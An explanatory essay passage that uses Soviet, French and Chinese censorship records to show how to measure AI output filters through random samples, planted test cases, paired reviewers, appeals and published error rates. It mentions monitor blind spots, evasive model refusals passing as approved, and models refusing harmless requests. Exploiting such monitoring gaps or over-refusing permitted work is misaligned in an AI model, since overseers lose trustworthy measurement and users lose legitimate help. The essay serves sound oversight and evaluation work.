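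Dividing the number of objections by the number of works inspected can reverse a comparison. In 1954 the Vitebsk censors inspected 385 portraits and 56 paintings from the city's art workshop, and ordered changes to 12 portraits and eight paintings. That was more portraits than paintings, but only 3 percent of the portraits compared with 14 percent of the paintings. The rate may have been lower for portraits because those of leaders had to follow officially approved models, so the artists knew what the censors wanted.

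An AI developer can avoid many of these gaps by deciding in advance what to keep. If it stores only the outputs its filter blocked, it will have a record like the French register of refused prints. It also needs a random sample of all other outputs, each stored with the versions of the model and the rules that applied at the time. Since this means keeping private conversations, the developer should limit who can read them and for how long. The sample should include the model's own refusals and evasive answers, because the filter will normally pass a polite refusal and log it as an approved output.

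### Sampling passed and blocked outputs

The head of the Vitebsk office reported that from 1956 to 1958 the district newspapers had disclosed no listed secrets. That could mean the papers contained none or that his censors had read them carelessly. A random sample makes such a report more useful because, if the sample contains no misses, we can calculate how many could remain.

Suppose a filter passes 100 million outputs a day, and careful reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without finding a harmful one. If the true share of harmful outputs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent. So at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the reviewers can't rule out a rate of 0.1 percent, or 100,000 harmful outputs a day. This upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the sample size, so to lower it to 100 harmful outputs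 a day, reviewers would have to read three million outputs without finding a harmful one.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognize every harmful output they read. If they recognize only half, the limit doubles to 200,000 a day.

The developer should also sample what the filter blocked. Suppose it blocks another million outputs a day, and reviewers judge that 400 of a random 1,000 were acceptable. Scaled up, that is about 400,000 false alarms and 600,000 correct blocks a day. Together with the first sample, this gives a rough lower limit on the share of harmful outputs the filter catches:

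600,000 ÷ (600,000 + 100,000) = 86 percent.

Using the same figures, the developer could correctly say that the filter blocks only 0.4 percent of acceptable outputs, and a critic could correctly say that 40 percent of its blocks are wrong. The developer's figure is useful to an ordinary user who wants to know how often to expect a wrongful block. Someone who has just been blocked needs the critic's figure to judge how likely it is that the filter made a mistake.

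Random samples will seldom include the rarest harms. If one of the 100 million outputs that the filter passed contains working instructions for a weapon, a sample of 3,000 has about a one in 33,000 chance of including it. A developer can improve the odds somewhat by taking a larger sample from outputs that scored just below the filter's threshold. It would need to report that group separately, because counting the extra doubtful cases in the overall results would make the filter look worse than it is.

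### Planted tests

A tester can check whether reviewers catch rare harms by planting cases whose correct verdict it already knows. China's internet regulator commissioned a system like this in 2020 to plant illegal posts on commercial platforms. The purchasing information that Batke and Edelson cite shows what the regulator ordered, but not how well the system worked or what it found.

The regulator had good reason to test the platforms itself. Sina's managers knew which directives they had disobeyed, but a company that depends on lively discussion has little reason to report its own leniency. An AI regulator could likewise send requests from ordinary-looking accounts. The developer should not know which accounts these are, because it could then review them more strictly.

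As described, however, the Chinese system measured only misses, so a platform that deleted every post would have passed every test. Each forbidden test case therefore needs a similar-looking harmless partner. For example, a request for a poison's formula could be paired with a request for first aid after someone has swallowed it. If a filter stops 190 of 200 forbidden requests and 60 of their 200 harmless partners, it has a 95 percent catch rate and a 30 percent false-alarm rate on these difficult cases. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the tester chose the mix of cases.

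Planted cases are also limited to what the tester thought of. A filter can catch all 200 and still miss a wording that users have invented since, so the developer should add new cases based on misses found in random samples and outside reports. It should also replace the old cases, because a filter trained on them may do well on them and badly on everything else.

### A second reader

During the 1930s the Belarusian office reviewed texts before publication and again afterwards. Its leaders forbade the same person to do both reviews, and gave the later one to their most experienced and educated staff. According to Guzhalovskii, they took this precaution because a mistake could lead to public embarrassment and the confiscation of a print run. Confiscations continued anyway as the purges kept producing new enemies of the people. A censor could pass a book correctly under the current rules and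 appear to have made a mistake a month later. To measure an AI output reviewer's accuracy fairly, a developer has to judge each decision by the rules that applied when the reviewer made it.

Two readers who judge the same outputs separately can also help estimate how many violations both of them missed. Suppose reviewer A finds 80 harmful outputs in a batch and reviewer B finds 60, including 48 that A also found. A found 48 of B's 60, or 80 percent. If A is equally good at finding the ones B missed, A's 80 are about 80 percent of the total:

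estimated total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100.

Between them they found 92, so about eight remain. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The method fails when both readers overlook the same things. Two copies of one model would find the same 80 outputs, and the formula would then estimate a total of 80, with none missed. Historians who applied the formula to state papers and trial records would also underestimate what is missing, because a notorious pamphlet was likely to appear in both.

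The second reader also needs the right incentive. In Vitebsk, a censor named Lazakovich checked the district newspapers for four years, and his superiors criticized him for not drawing general conclusions from them. In 1961 he drew two, about the papers' grammar and their anti-religious articles. His superiors complained that these were trivial and took him off the work, but the office later cited both in its annual report as a good example. In 1962 the head of the office told his staff that a newspaper could not be without faults, and that finding none suggested they could not read. A checker under that pressure will probably report something even when there is no fault. If a developer pays outside testers for each violation they find, it should occasionally give them a batch it believes is clean and count the violations they report.

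### Appeals

An appeal brings in someone with a reason to look for false alarms. French authors had the right to ask for a second censor, which also helped the office check the first censor's work. In a note on one refused manuscript, the censor told the director that if the author asked for a second reader, the new report would let the director judge how accurate the first one was.

The number of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the number of wrongful blocks. In the earlier example, the filter wrongly blocked 400,000 outputs a day. If 10,000 users appeal and 6,000 succeed, the company corrects 1.5 percent of those wrongful blocks. Most chatbot users will probably rephrase the request or try another model, and those who get a vague answer may not know that they have anything to appeal. Appeals could rise because the filter has become worse or only because the company has made the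 appeal button easier to find.

Appeals are still useful because they bring in cases the developer would not have thought to test. For example, a random sample of 1,000 blocked outputs may contain nothing in Tibetan, but appeals from a few Tibetan speakers can reveal that the filter misclassifies Tibetan text. The developer can then take a proper sample of Tibetan outputs to see how common the problem is.

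Hardly anyone appeals against a miss, because the user who received the harmful output usually wanted it. Other people need a way to report misses, and somebody has to check their reports. In 1938 two local officials in the Belarusian district of Sirotino organized a discussion of hidden insults in a tear-off calendar. They claimed that Lenin's tie looked like a dog's head and that Stalin was smoking two pipes. The district censor called the claims a "counter-revolutionary lie" rather than counting them as misses by his colleagues, and this accusation could have been dangerous for the two officials.

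### Published error rates

Meta has published figures for both kinds of error, but they cover different sets of content. Its estimate of how much violent and graphic content remained on Facebook measures misses in one category on one platform. Its figure for wrongful removals, less than 0.1 percent, is a share of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram. If Meta had removed 0.3 percent of all that content, nearly a third of the removals could still have been wrong. To calculate the share of violations Meta caught, outsiders would also need the number of correct removals in the same category and period.

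*InfoOps Bench* makes the two errors easier to compare. Claude Opus 5 promoted claims from state campaigns much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol (13 percent against 44), but it also wrote posts about uncontroversial facts less often (70 percent against 95). Which model did better depends on how much harm a propaganda post does compared with the nuisance of refusing a harmless one. The test also applies the same standard to every model, although their developers' rules may differ.

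A useful audit would publish the number of outputs, the number blocked, the size of each sample and the verdicts, all for the same period and under the same rules. Outsiders could then repeat the calculation. Robertson's readers can find his error only because he printed the full calculation and not just the 2.75 percent.
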